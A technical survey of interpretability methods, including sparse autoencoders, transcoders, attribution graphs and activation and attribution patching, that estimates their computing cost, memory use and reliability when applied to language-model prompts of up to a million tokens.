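# Circuit discovery and sparse dictionaries on very long prompts: computing cost and reliability

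## The methods, and what grows when the prompt grows

Mechanistic interpretability explains a neural network's output by the computation inside the network. Researchers record the numbers that pass through a trained model on some input and look for the few that matter to the result. Circuit discovery is the search for the parts of the model, and the connections between them, that produce a particular output. A sparse dictionary is a second network that rewrites the model's internal numbers as a short list of features, many of which a person can name. Researchers often combine the two by training the dictionaries first and then tracing circuits among the features.

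Nearly all of this work uses prompts of a few sentences at most, but the leading language models accept about a million tokens. Whether the methods work on prompts that long depends on how the models process text and on what each method has to compute.

### Inside the model

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) studied how an 18-layer research model at Anthropic continues the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball", to which it gave a probability of 65%. If each word is one token and the colon is another, the prompt length, T, is 8.

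The model turns each token into a vector, a list of thousands of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers, each of which reads the vector and adds something to it. This running sum, one vector per token position, is the residual stream. Two kinds of component make these additions. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a small network that works on one position at a time. Attention is the only component that moves information between positions. By the last layer, the vector at "of" has to favour "basketball", but the name that determines this answer is four tokens earlier, so attention must have carried information from the name to "of".

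Each layer has several attention heads. At every position, each head computes three vectors from the longer residual stream vector: a query, a key and a value. It scores the query at one position against the keys at that position and all earlier ones, turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one (the softmax function), and outputs the average of the values under those weights. Rosser, Redondo García and colleagues (2025), in *Stream*, write these steps as S = QKᵀ, P = softmax(S) and O = PV, where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all T positions. Every head in every layer has its own attention pattern P, a table with T rows and T columns. No position can draw on a later one, so only the cells on and below the diagonal are used, which is 36 of the 64 for the Jordan prompt.

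After reading the prompt, the model produces its answer one token at a time, and generating each one requires the keys and values of all earlier tokens. Software keeps these in memory, in the key-value cache. Every token adds the same amount to the cache, so it grows in proportion to T. Rosser and colleagues mistakenly call the growth quadratic. Many models shrink the cache by letting several query heads share one key head and one value head. In Qwen3-4B, the small open model that *Recursive Sparse Attention* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adapts for longer texts, four query heads share each pair.

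The attention pattern grows with the square of T, but running a model normally doesn't require storing it. The output of a head at one position is Σ exp(sⱼ)vⱼ divided by Σ exp(sⱼ), where sⱼ is the score for position j, vⱼ is the value there, and both sums run over the positions so far. A program can compute these sums in blocks. It loads a block of keys and values, computes their scores, adds the results to two running totals, and discards the scores before loading the next block. It also tracks the largest score so far and rescales the totals when that changes, to prevent the exponentials from overflowing. FlashAttention, the best-known algorithm of this kind, gives the same answer as the standard calculation, apart from rounding. Its memory use grows only in proportion to T, but it still computes every score. Many interpretability researchers want to inspect the full attention pattern,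 which is never stored during a normal run, and having the program write it out loses the memory saving.

### Four methods on one prompt

Activation patching tests a part of the model by swapping its contents. A researcher runs the model on the Jordan prompt and on a second prompt of the same length, such as "Fact: Tiger Woods plays the sport of", and saves the internal activations from the second run. The researcher then runs the Jordan prompt again, but overwrites the residual stream vector at "Jordan" after, for example, layer 10 with the one saved from "Woods". If "basketball" becomes less likely and "golf" more likely, the vector at that place carried the athlete's identity. If neither probability changes, the information was somewhere else or in more than one place. The test is causal and needs no dictionary, but each run tests only the place where the swap happened. Attribution patching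 estimates the effects of many swaps at once by multiplying the gradient of the output with respect to each activation by the change the swap would make to that activation. The estimate is accurate only to the extent that the output responds linearly to the swap.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) replaces single neurons with learned features as the units of explanation. Most neurons respond to many unrelated things, probably because models represent far more concepts than they have neurons. An SAE takes an activation vector h, for instance the residual stream at "Jordan", and computes z = f(W₁h + b₁) and then ĥ = W₂z + b₂, where f outputs no negative values. The vector z is much longer than h, often 32 times as long or more (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025, *circuit-tracer*). Training brings ĥ close to h while keeping nearly all the entries of z at zero. Each entry of z is a feature, and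 the few that are not zero at "Jordan" (one might respond to basketball players, another to surnames) are the SAE's description of that vector. The difference between h and ĥ is the reconstruction error. To name a feature, researchers run the SAE over a large body of text and read the passages where the feature is most active. The name therefore depends on the passages they searched and may not fit how the feature behaves in other kinds of text.

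A transcoder uses the same two equations, but it reads the input of an MLP and predicts the MLP's output. An SAE describes the model's state between two steps, whereas a transcoder can replace a step. Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads from one layer's residual stream and helps to predict the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. At "Jordan" they found features sensitive to "Michael", a feature in layer 1 that already picks out the pair "Michael Jordan", and features for other celebrities. They also found some that fit no single description, including one that is more active on the word "synergy" than on the name. When they replaced all the MLPs of the 18-layer model with their largest transcoder, the most likely next token stayed the same on half of a varied set of test prompts. The set excluded easier prompts, on which the original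 model was more than 80% confident.

An attribution graph connects the features for one prompt and one output. Its nodes are the prompt tokens, the features active at each position, the reconstruction errors and the likely output tokens. To compute the edges, Ameisen and colleagues keep the attention patterns and the divisors that normalize the model's vectors fixed at their values from the actual run. With transcoders in place of the MLPs, the direct effect of one feature on another is then linear. It equals the source feature's activation times a fixed weight, and the input to any feature is exactly the sum of its incoming edges. One backward pass from a feature gives all of these edges. For the Jordan prompt, the graph has two main paths. One runs from "plays" and "sport" to features that favour naming a sport. The other runs from "Michael Jordan" to basketball features, which raise the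 score of "basketball" and lower that of "football". To check this, they suppressed each group of features in turn. The output changed a lot and the other group changed much less, as one would expect of parallel paths.

Because the attention patterns are held fixed, the graph shows which information moved from "Jordan" to "of" but not why the heads attended to "Jordan". This omission does little harm here, but it does more on another prompt that Ameisen and colleagues tried, which mentions Aunt Sally and ends a sentence later at the word "Aunt". The model continues with "Sally". The graph links the earlier "Sally" to the output but doesn't show how the model found it, which is the part of the example that matters. Long prompts presumably require many lookups like this, since the relevant sentence may be one of tens of thousands.

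### How long prompts are, and how short the studied ones

A model's context window is the largest number of tokens it can handle at once. In late 2026, a window of about a million tokens is normal for the leading commercial models. Anthropic's *Models overview* gives that figure for all four of the company's latest models, including the cheapest, Claude Haiku 5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens for that model, of which the prompt can fill 922,000. Google's Gemini 4 Argon also has a window of a million tokens, which Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon (high)* equates to roughly 1,500 A4 pages. All the methods described above need access to a model's internals, so researchers outside the companies depend on models with public weights, whose windows can be smaller. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B* gives a maximum of about 256,000 tokens for the Gemma 4 family.

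Published circuit studies use very short prompts. The ones that Ameisen and colleagues list from their development work are all well under 50 tokens, and include "5 + 3 =", a French sentence about the seasons and a line of Python. For their quantitative tests they used only 260 short extracts from a public collection of training text, because graphs take a lot of computing to make. Rosser and colleagues remark that many recent papers leave anything beyond 100 tokens to future work, and one public tool for building attribution graphs is limited to 64 tokens. A million-token prompt is 125,000 times as long as the Jordan prompt.

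### Running the methods and believing them

The first question about very long prompts is whether anyone has the computing time and memory to run the methods at all. The residual stream, the key-value cache and the number of active features grow in proportion to the prompt length T. Attention patterns relate pairs of positions and attribution graphs relate pairs of features, so both can grow with the square of T. Activation patching has more places to test in a longer prompt, and each test requires a run over the whole prompt.

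Long prompts may also make the output less reliable. A dictionary learns from activations on text windows of a fixed training context length, and a late position in a long prompt may lie far beyond that length. The dictionary processes one vector at a time, with no direct information about position, and Ameisen and colleagues even shuffle the training vectors token by token. Length can therefore affect the dictionary only through the vectors. If the residual stream looks much the same at position 800,000 as at position 800, a dictionary trained on short texts should work equally well at both. If it looks different, the reconstruction error may rise, which is easy to measure. It would be harder to notice if a feature stayed active for a different reason and its label no longer fit.

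Dictionaries can fail on unfamiliar input. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malware written with scrambled spelling and odd capitals, and the model refused. Almost every node on the scrambled words in the attribution graph was an error node, and the researchers could not trace the refusal back to its source. This example shows how a graph looks when the dictionary fails to represent the input, but the prompt was quite short, so it is not evidence about the effect of length.

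The model itself can also fail on very long prompts. Developers often train a long-context model mainly on shorter texts and then stretch its system for encoding positions, which doesn't always work. Wang and colleagues used YaRN, a common stretching technique, to extend Qwen3-4B beyond its training length of about 32,000 tokens. On RULER, a set of synthetic long-context tasks, the extended model scored 1.6 at a million tokens, compared with 60.5 for their own design. Even a perfectly accurate explanation of the output of a model that performs this badly would describe a malfunction.

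### A model for the arithmetic

The table uses one hypothetical model to make costs easier to compare. Its assumed shape is meant to be plausible for a fairly small model that an academic group could run.

| Quantity | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| Parameters | 8 billion |
| Layers | 32 |
| Attention heads per layer | 32 |
| Width (numbers in one residual stream vector) | 4,096 |
| Storage per number | 16 bits, or 2 bytes |
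| Active features per token position, over all layers | 100 |
| Prompt lengths | 1,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 tokens |

At 1,500 pages per million tokens, the shortest of these prompts (1,000 tokens) is a page and a half long, and the middle one (100,000 tokens) is 150 pages long. Even the shortest is many times longer than the prompts that circuit studies normally use.

The number of active features is the least certain entry. Ameisen and colleagues report on the order of a hundred per token position for their cross-layer transcoders and elsewhere give a target in the low hundreds, so 100 is at the bottom of the range. Separate transcoders for each layer would probably have more, because several layers often each need their own feature to do what a cross-layer transcoder can do with one. The total number of active features scales linearly with this number, but the number of possible edges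 between them scales with its square, so 200 active features per position instead of 100 would mean four times as many possible edges.

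## Running and training sparse dictionaries on long text

A sparse dictionary processes one vector at a time, so every token takes the same amount of computation, wherever it appears in the prompt. The total grows linearly with the prompt length T, and running the dictionary is the step least affected by long prompts. Training a dictionary on long texts is harder, mainly because the training data should mix vectors from many different texts.

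### Applying a dictionary

The encoder multiplies a vector of d numbers by a matrix with one row for each of the dictionary's n features. This takes n × d multiplications and about as many additions, or about 2 × n × d operations per token in each layer. The decoder only adds up the vectors of the k active features, which takes 2 × k × d operations. With 50 active features out of 32,768, decoding takes about 1/650 as many operations as encoding.

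In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of 32,768 and 131,072 features for every layer of Llama-3.1-8B, which has the same depth and width as the example model. These sizes are still typical. For example, the Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) has 65,536 features per layer for Qwen3-8B. Encoding one token in all 32 layers of the example model takes 8.6 billion operations with the smaller Llama Scope size and 34 billion with the larger.

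The model's own forward pass takes about two operations per parameter for each token, or 16 billion per token, plus the operations for attention. At position t, each layer compares a query with t keys and averages t values, which takes about 4dt operations. Averaged over a prompt of T tokens and summed over 32 layers, this comes to roughly 262,000 × T operations per token. Attention therefore takes more operations than the rest of the model when the prompt is longer than about 61,000 tokens.

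| Prompt length | Model's forward pass, operations per token | Encoding with 32,768 features per layer, relative to the model | Encoding with 131,072 features per layer, relative to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 16 billion | 53% | 211% |
| 100,000 | 42 billion | 20% | 81% |
| 1,000,000 | 278 billion | 3% | 12% |

Encoding with the larger dictionary takes twice as much compute as running the model on a page and a half of text, but only an eighth as much on a million tokens. Anyone with enough compute to run the model on a very long prompt can therefore encode the prompt too. These ratios would be higher for a model that restricts attention in some of its layers, because its forward pass would take less compute.

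Memory is also manageable, because the program can encode a few thousand positions at a time and keep only the active features. Encoding a million tokens at once would fill 262 GB for one layer, since the larger encoder produces 131,072 numbers per token before the program discards the inactive features. A researcher who needs only one layer or a few hundred positions can skip encoding the rest, but the model still has to process the whole prompt.

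### Storing activations and features

The residual stream of the example model takes up 262 KB per token (4,096 × 2 bytes × 32 layers). He and colleagues calculate that the activations of a single layer take up 4,096 times as much space as the text.

Active features take much less space to store. The larger dictionaries have 4.2 million features across all layers, so each active feature needs only a 4-byte index and 2 bytes for its value.

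| What is stored | 1,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens | 1,000,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, all layers | 262 MB | 26 GB | 262 GB |
| 100 active features per token | 0.6 MB | 60 MB | 600 MB |
| 1,600 active features per token | 10 MB | 960 MB | 9.6 GB |

The middle row uses the example model's 100 active features per token. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a cross-layer transcoder for the 36 layers of Qwen3-8B with exactly 360 active features per token. Separate SAEs for each layer have far more in total, with about 50 per layer in Llama Scope, or 1,600 over 32 layers. Even at 1,600 per token, the active features of a million-token prompt fit in a laptop's memory.

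The raw activations at a million tokens are too big for the memory of a single graphics processor (GPU) but fit on an ordinary disk. They are comparable in size to the key-value cache, which at this length takes 524 GB if every attention head has its own keys and values, or 131 GB if four query heads share each pair.

Storing only the features discards the reconstruction error, which can be large. The transcoder that Zhuo and colleagues recommend leaves an average of 27% of the variance in MLP outputs unexplained across layers, and more in the middle layers. The stored features are enough to find where in a long prompt a given feature was active. But an attribution graph also needs the error vectors, one per layer and position, which take as much space as the residual stream. A researcher has to either store them or run the model again.

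### The size of the dictionaries

An SAE and a per-layer transcoder of the same size have the same number of parameters, since each has one encoder and one decoder per layer. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature has a separate decoder vector for every layer it writes to. In a 32-layer model, a feature in the first layer has 32 decoder vectors and a feature in the last layer has one, so the average is 16.5. Ameisen and colleagues state that, for a model with L layers, a cross-layer transcoder has about L/2 times as many decoder parameters as per-layer transcoders with the same number of features.

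| Dictionary for the example model, 32,768 features per layer | Encoder parameters | Decoder parameters | Total size |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs on all layers | 4.3 billion | 4.3 billion | 17 GB |
| Per-layer transcoders | 4.3 billion | 4.3 billion | 17 GB |
| Cross-layer transcoder | 4.3 billion | 71 billion | 150 GB |

The model itself takes up 16 GB. By the same count, the transcoder that Zhuo and colleagues trained for Qwen3-8B has about 94 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as the model itself. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides SAEs and per-layer transcoders for Gemma 3 models of up to 27 billion parameters, but cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest, which have 270 million and 1 billion parameters.

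Cross-layer transcoders have more parameters than per-layer ones, but Ameisen and colleagues found that for the same training compute they perform as well or better, depending on the metric, because they need far fewer features in total. Having fewer active features per token matters more as prompts get longer, since each active feature is a potential node in the attribution graph.

None of these sizes depends on T, but the dictionary still takes up GPU memory. *circuit-tracer*, the open-source library by Hanna and colleagues, keeps the decoders on disk and loads them only when needed, so its memory use stays close to that of the model alone. This works because only the encoder has to compute every feature at every position.

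Offloading probably helps less on long prompts. With 100 active features per token, an 8-token prompt needs the decoder vectors of at most 800 features, or about 110 MB for the cross-layer transcoder in the table. A 100,000-token prompt has 10 million feature activations, and the whole dictionary has only about a million features. Common features will account for many of the activations, but a large part of the 150 GB will probably be needed at some point. The program can still load the decoders one layer at a time, which saves memory but means reading much more from disk.

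### What training costs

Ameisen and colleagues estimate the compute needed to train cross-layer transcoders for two of Google's open Gemma 2 models. For the 2B model, a transcoder with 2 million features, trained on 1 billion tokens, would take 3.8 × 10²⁰ operations, or roughly 210 hours on one H100, an Nvidia data-centre GPU. For the 9B model, a transcoder with 5 million features, trained on 3 billion tokens, would take 6.9 × 10²¹ operations, or 3,844 H100 hours.

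A common rule of thumb estimates training compute at six operations per parameter per token. For these transcoders, it gives 4.0 × 10²⁰ and 7.3 × 10²¹ operations, close to the published estimates. The rule does not account for the length of the text windows or the language model's forward passes over the training text. On short windows, running the 2B model over a billion tokens would add only a percent or two to the estimate.

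Most of the computation is in the decoder, and much of it can be avoided by skipping inactive features. McDougall and colleagues report that the number of operations for multi-layer dictionaries grows with the square of the number of layers if the program decodes every feature, but roughly in proportion to the number of layers with specialized code for sparse decoding. Zhuo and colleagues made each training step 2.9 times faster in this way. As training the dictionary takes less computation, producing the activations becomes a larger share of the total, and this is the part that grows with the window length.

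Researchers can generate the activations once and store them, or regenerate them for every training run. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, stored them. The project trained more than 400 SAEs on 4 to 16 billion tokens each and saved about 20 pebibytes of activations, or some 22 million GB. Activations from one place in one layer of the 9B model took about 100 tebibytes for 8 billion tokens, at 32 bits per number. They found that storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically cost at most a tenth as much as generating them again.

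He et al. didn't have enough storage to save the activations for reuse. Instead, their language model fills a buffer with activations, the SAE trains on them in random order, and the model refills the buffer when half of it has been used. This makes it possible to train an SAE for an 8-billion-parameter model on one A100, an older Nvidia GPU. However, the model has to process the same text again for every new dictionary size.

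Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) present *CLT-Forge*, an open-source library for training cross-layer transcoders. It rounds the stored activations to 8 bits and then compresses them, which shrinks the files by a factor of up to 3.6 but introduces a 12.5% error in the restored activations. For a run on 300 million tokens with Llama-3.2-1B, they report that the cache shrank from about 20 TB to around 4 TB, a factor of about five, which doesn't quite fit the stated maximum of 3.6. The library also splits the features across GPUs and switches to sparse decoding once few enough features are active. The run, with 65,536 features in each of 16 layers, took 17 hours on eight H100s.

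Longer windows strengthen the case for storing activations instead of regenerating them, because each vector takes more compute to regenerate but no more space to store.

### Why the training windows are short

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao et al. (2024) used windows of only 64 tokens in all their experiments, including when they trained a 16-million-feature SAE on GPT-4. He et al. truncated every document to 1,024 tokens.

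The computing that attention requires is the obvious reason to keep windows short. The example model would need about 9 H100 hours to produce activations for a billion training tokens with windows of 1,000 tokens, 23 hours with windows of 100,000 and 154 hours with windows of a million, at the efficiency that Ameisen and colleagues assume. Measurements from ordinary model training show the same pattern. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) reports that the computing needed to train models of 20 to 750 million parameters is fairly stable for short windows and rises noticeably beyond about 8,000 tokens. The rise comes earlier than in the example because attention makes up a larger share of the work in small models. *NSP* (2026) reports that in training on texts of mixed length, a few long texts account for most of the computing in a batch, while short ones supply most of the tokens.

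But 154 hours is less than the estimate for training the Gemma 2 2B transcoder, so the compute needed for attention can't be the whole explanation. Lack of variety is a bigger problem. A billion tokens make up a million texts of 1,000 tokens each, but only a thousand texts of a million tokens each. Activations from the same text tend to be highly correlated, as He and colleagues note, so training on a thousand texts would cover far fewer subjects and styles. The 40 billion tokens that Gao and colleagues used for GPT-4 amount to 625 million snippets of 64 tokens, but would have made only 40,000 texts of a million tokens.

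One remedy is to run the model on many long texts and keep only a sample of positions from each. This restores the variety but wastes most of the computing. Keeping 1,000 positions from each of a million texts, each a million tokens long, would take about 154,000 H100 hours with the example model. That is 40 times the estimate for training the Gemma 2 9B transcoder.

Shuffling runs into the same difficulty. Ameisen and colleagues found that training without shuffling gave significantly worse results, so each batch should mix tokens from many texts. A perfect shuffle requires having all the activations on disk at once, so *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shuffles within a pool of documents instead. Lieberum and colleagues shuffled in buckets of about a million activations and guessed that a perfect shuffle would do little better. A bucket of that size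 holds a thousand texts of 1,000 tokens, but only one text of a million tokens, so shuffling it would not mix tokens from different texts. Mixing a thousand texts of that length would require a bucket of a billion vectors, or 8 TB for each layer of the example model.

Mixing long and short texts would avoid most of this computation. If a tenth of the billion tokens came from million-token windows and the rest from short ones, producing the activations would take about 24 H100 hours, and the short texts would still supply 900,000 different documents. The dictionary would also train on some late positions, but from only a hundred texts.

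## Activation patching when every position is a candidate

Activation patching has no training costs, but a full sweep, which tests every layer at every position, takes a separate run for each test.

### The cost of a full sweep

As in the Jordan example, the researcher saves the activations from a run on an altered prompt and copies one of them into a run on the original. The effect of the patch is the change it makes to M, a number that summarizes the output, such as the score of "basketball" minus the score of "golf".

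*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) patches in the opposite direction, copying activations from the original run into the altered one. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) explain in *AtP* that this tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the original behaviour, while overwriting an activation in the original run tests whether it is necessary.

Activation patching requires one unpatched run of the model on each of the two prompts. Patching the residual stream at each position after each of the example model's 32 layers takes another 32 × T runs, or 3.2 million for a prompt of 100,000 tokens.

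The example model needs 16 billion operations per token for the parameters and an average of 262,000 × T for attention, as counted earlier. One forward pass over the whole prompt therefore takes about (1.6 × 10¹⁰)T + (2.6 × 10⁵)T² operations. The table is based on an assumed rate of 5 × 10¹⁴ operations per second on an H100, the same rate as in the earlier estimates for training transcoders.

| Prompt length | One forward pass | Runs in a full sweep | H100 time for the sweep |
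|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.03 seconds | 32,000 | 17 minutes |
| 100,000 | 8.4 seconds | 3.2 million | 7,500 hours |
| 1,000,000 | 9.3 minutes | 32 million | 4.9 million hours |

At 100,000 tokens, explaining one output takes about twice as much computing as training the transcoder for Gemma 2 9B. At a million tokens, the sweep would take almost 7,000 GPUs a month. The number of runs grows with T and the attention computing in each run grows with T², so the total approaches cubic growth.

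These figures are for whole residual stream vectors. Testing each attention head separately would take 32 times as many runs. Testing individual neurons would take even more. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion for a 1,024-token prompt in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, counting each neuron once per position.

Sweeps are slow even on ordinary prompts. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports that a sweep over every layer and position of a 7-billion-parameter model took about 24 hours on a V100, an older Nvidia GPU, for 100 prompts that each contained a review. This is about 14 minutes per prompt.

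### Fewer and cheaper runs

A patch can only affect later positions and higher layers. In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) show this with the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" in a small Gemma 3 model. At layer 21, they replaced "Texas" with "California" in the residual stream at "Dallas", and the answer changed from "Austin" to "Sacramento". Nothing changed at earlier positions or in lower layers.

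A program can therefore reuse the key-value cache for all positions before the patch and start computing at the patched layer. Averaged over a full sweep, this saves about three quarters of the parameter operations and two thirds of the attention operations. The sweep at 100,000 tokens then takes about 2,300 hours instead of 7,500. The program must also store the residual stream of the original run.

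The cache helps much more when the candidates are near the end of the prompt. Patching every layer at the last 100 positions takes 3,200 runs, but each processes at most 100 tokens, so all of them together take less than a minute. Patching only these positions is enough to study how the model processes a question placed after a long document, but not how it processes the document itself.

A researcher can search the document from large spans to small ones. Kramár and colleagues describe a version that patches fixed blocks of components, then looks inside the blocks with the largest effects. With 100,000 tokens, one could patch 100 blocks of 1,000 positions, split the block with the largest effect into 100 spans of 10, and then test each of the 10 positions in the span with the largest effect. Over 32 layers, this takes 6,720 runs, or 16 H100 hours. Following the top five blocks, and the top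 span in each, would take 49 H100 hours.

The search relies on a block's effect being roughly the sum of the effects of its parts. If one sentence in a block raises the answer's score and another lowers it, the block may appear unimportant. Kramár and colleagues still recommend trying blocks when a full sweep would take too much compute because the context is long and there are many layers. When there are many prompt pairs, they instead recommend patching random subsets of components and comparing the average results for subsets with and without each component.

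Researchers can also choose in advance which positions to patch. *How do Large Language Models Understand Relevance?* (2025) patches four groups of positions: the documents, the query, the instruction and the last token. For a model with 32 layers, this takes 128 runs at any prompt length, but it can't show which part of a document matters.

Another option is to patch only attention heads, as *Failure by Interference* (2025) does to save computing. Testing all 1,024 heads of the example model at the last position takes little computing, because the earlier tokens are cached and each run processes only one token. For long prompts, the obvious candidates are retrieval heads, which copy information from far back in the text. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) describes the usual way to find them. Researchers hide a sentence (the "needle") in irrelevant text, ask a question about it,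 and measure how much of the needle each head retrieves while the model copies out the answer. Heads that combine or compare information without copying it could score low and be left out of the search.

### Estimating every patch from one gradient

Attribution patching avoids the separate runs. It estimates the effect of replacing an activation a with its counterpart a′ from the altered run as

(a′ − a) · ∂M/∂a,

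where the gradient ∂M/∂a comes from the original run. This is the first-order term of a Taylor expansion. One forward pass on each prompt gives a and a′ for every component and position. One backward pass then gives the gradient of M with respect to all of them.

A backward pass takes about twice as much computing as a forward pass, so the whole procedure takes about as much as four forward passes. That is 34 seconds at 100,000 tokens and 37 minutes at a million.

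Memory is a bigger obstacle. A normal forward pass can discard most intermediate results, but a backward pass uses them again. If each layer stores the equivalent of 16 vectors per token, including the queries, keys, values and the MLP's wide inner vectors, the example model needs 4.2 MB per token. That comes to 420 GB at 100,000 tokens and 4.2 TB at a million, while a standard H100 has 80 GB.

The usual remedy is gradient checkpointing, which saves only the residual stream between layers and recomputes the rest, one layer at a time, during the backward pass. This reduces the saved activations to 26 GB at 100,000 tokens and 262 GB at a million, but adds about one forward pass of computation. A million tokens would still require several GPUs, or moving data between the GPU and main memory.

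| Method for the example model | H100 time, 100,000 tokens | H100 time, 1,000,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Full sweep | 7,500 hours | 4.9 million hours |
| Full sweep, reusing earlier positions and lower layers | 2,300 hours | 1.6 million hours |
| Search from large spans to one position | 16 hours | 1,500 hours |
| Four fixed spans, every layer | 18 minutes | 20 hours |
| Attribution patching with checkpointing | 42 seconds | 46 minutes |

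The large-to-small search at a million tokens assumes three rounds of 100 spans.

### Errors in the estimate

Attribution patching can miss important components, and Kramár and colleagues identify two common reasons. First, when a head already gives almost all its attention to one position, a small change to a query or key makes hardly any difference, so the gradient is close to zero even though the actual swap may be large enough to move the attention elsewhere. Second, a component may affect the output both directly and through later layers, with the two effects nearly canceling. A small error in estimating either effect can then make the overall estimate far too low.

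The first problem may be more common in long prompts. To retrieve one sentence from 100,000 tokens, an attention head has to give that sentence more weight than all the other tokens combined, which pushes the softmax towards the region where its gradients are tiny.

Kramár and colleagues' improved version, AtP*, recomputes the attention weights for each swapped query and key, and uses the gradient only for the rest of the model. The obvious method for keys requires compute proportional to T³, but theirs requires no more than the attention in a normal forward pass. To reduce cancellation, AtP* repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer. These extra passes would add about 10 H100 hours at a million tokens. In tests on models of up to 12 billion parameters, both versions of attribution patching found the most important components with less compute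 than the alternatives, but the prompts were at most a few dozen tokens long.

Integrated gradients are another remedy for flat regions. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes their use in edge attribution patching (EAP), which scores the connections between components. This variant, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several points between the altered and original inputs instead of taking it only at the original. Using ten points would take about 4.6 H100 hours at a million tokens. *CircuitKIT* (2026) puts EAP-IG in a toolkit with slower methods that don't depend on a linear estimate, so users can check one circuit against another. Such checks are worthwhile because edge attribution patching didn't produce circuits that accounted reasonably well for the model's behaviour in the study of balanced parentheses in *Failure by Interference*.

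Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, found that most of the error in attribution patching comes from how the rest of the network responds to a patch, not from the patched component itself. To correct for this, they add the second-order term ½δᵀHδ, where δ = a′ − a and H is the matrix of second derivatives of M.

How much the correction helps depends on the task. One standard test, indirect object identification (IOI), uses sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should continue with "Mary". For the five most important heads in Llama-3.1-8B, the average error on this test fell from 20% of the range of true effects to 8% with a single-step correction, and to 4% when the correction was split into five steps. On recalling facts, the error fell only from 53% to 49%, even with five steps. The single-step version can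 also increase the error, which rose from 22% to 47% on IOI with a 410-million-parameter model.

The correction takes two backward passes per head, whereas plain attribution patching can cover all heads with one. Correcting all 1,024 heads would take about 10 H100 hours at 100,000 tokens. Zhang and Wang therefore recommend correcting only the estimates that a reliability score flags. On one task, this gave 97% of the improvement with 28% of the computation. They tested only single-token changes, so the size of the errors for larger edits to a document is unknown.

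Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, combine estimates with real patches. They noticed that on a given prompt, the errors of many components have the same sign. Their method patches a small sample of components, takes the median error, and shifts all the remaining estimates by that amount. It then uses the remaining computing time to patch the components with the largest estimates. For neurons in Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time only to patch the components with the largest estimates.

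They used 256 real patches per layer. In the example model, that would take 8,192 runs, or 19 H100 hours at 100,000 tokens. This is a manageable amount of compute, but the method would help only if the errors at different positions of a long document also tend to have the same sign.

### Circuits that distinguish positions

Attribution patching can score every position separately, but automatic methods often sum the scores over all positions and produce one circuit for the whole prompt. In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) show that summing can hide a connection whose effects cancel, since one that scores 100 at one position and −100 at another totals zero. They also show that a connection with small effects at many positions can outrank one with a large effect at a single position.

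Adding up a connection's scores across positions can distort its ranking in two ways. Positive and negative scores can cancel, and many small effects can outweigh one large effect. On IOI with GPT-2 small, allowing scores to cancel changed 17% of the top 1% of connections, compared with 4% from changing only the sample of prompts. Ranking connections by their total instead of their largest score made a similar difference. The second problem should grow with prompt length. For example, an effect of 0.01 at each of 100,000 positions adds up to 1,000, ten times as much as a single effect of 100.

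Position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP) scores each connection at each position and includes connections between positions. For each head, it swaps either a query or an earlier position's key or value, recomputes the head's output, and multiplies the change in that output by the gradient.

The graph gets very big on long prompts. Haklay and colleagues report an average of 25.7 million connections for IOI prompts in Llama-3-8B, which has as many layers and heads as the example model. By their rules, such a model has about 1.6 million connections within each position and 3,072 for each pair of positions. Nearly all connections are within positions on a 16-token prompt, but those between positions become the majority beyond about 1,000 tokens and number 15 trillion at 100,000 tokens. Storing a 16-bit score for each of those 15 trillion would take 31 TB.

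Averaging scores over many prompts is also difficult because the same position, such as position 7, may have a different role in each prompt. PEAP uses a schema to divide every prompt into the same sequence of labelled spans. For example, the span labelled "subject" could be "war" in "The war lasted from 1453 to 14" and "Black Plague", which has more tokens, in another prompt. PEAP adds up all the scores between two spans and treats the total as one connection, so circuits from prompts of different lengths can be compared.

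A language model can write the schema and apply it to each prompt. This worked best when Haklay and colleagues also marked the tokens that most influenced the output.

"Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery" tests PEAP on indirect object identification (IOI), completing a range of years, and gender bias in resolving pronouns, using 500 prompts to find each circuit and another 500 to evaluate it. The evaluation disables every connection outside the circuit and checks whether the model still predicts the same token. Position-aware circuits often preserved the prediction with far fewer connections than circuits that ignored position. The best automatically generated schemas did about as well as those written by people.

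Schemas would be less useful for long documents. If a 50,000-token report is one span, adding up the scores inside it brings back the cancellation that PEAP should prevent. Haklay and colleagues had a smaller version of this problem with IOI prompts, some of which have the two names in the opposite order. A schema that covered both orders would have had to put the names in one span and mix their signals, so they split the prompts into two datasets. Schemas also require every prompt to contain the same spans in the same order, which is rare among real contracts or code repositories.

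### Altering a long document

Patching copies a vector to the same position in another run, so the two prompts should line up token for token. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) replaces each name in place with another of the same type and token count. If the new name were one token longer, every later token would move by one position, and a patch there would also measure the effect of the shift.

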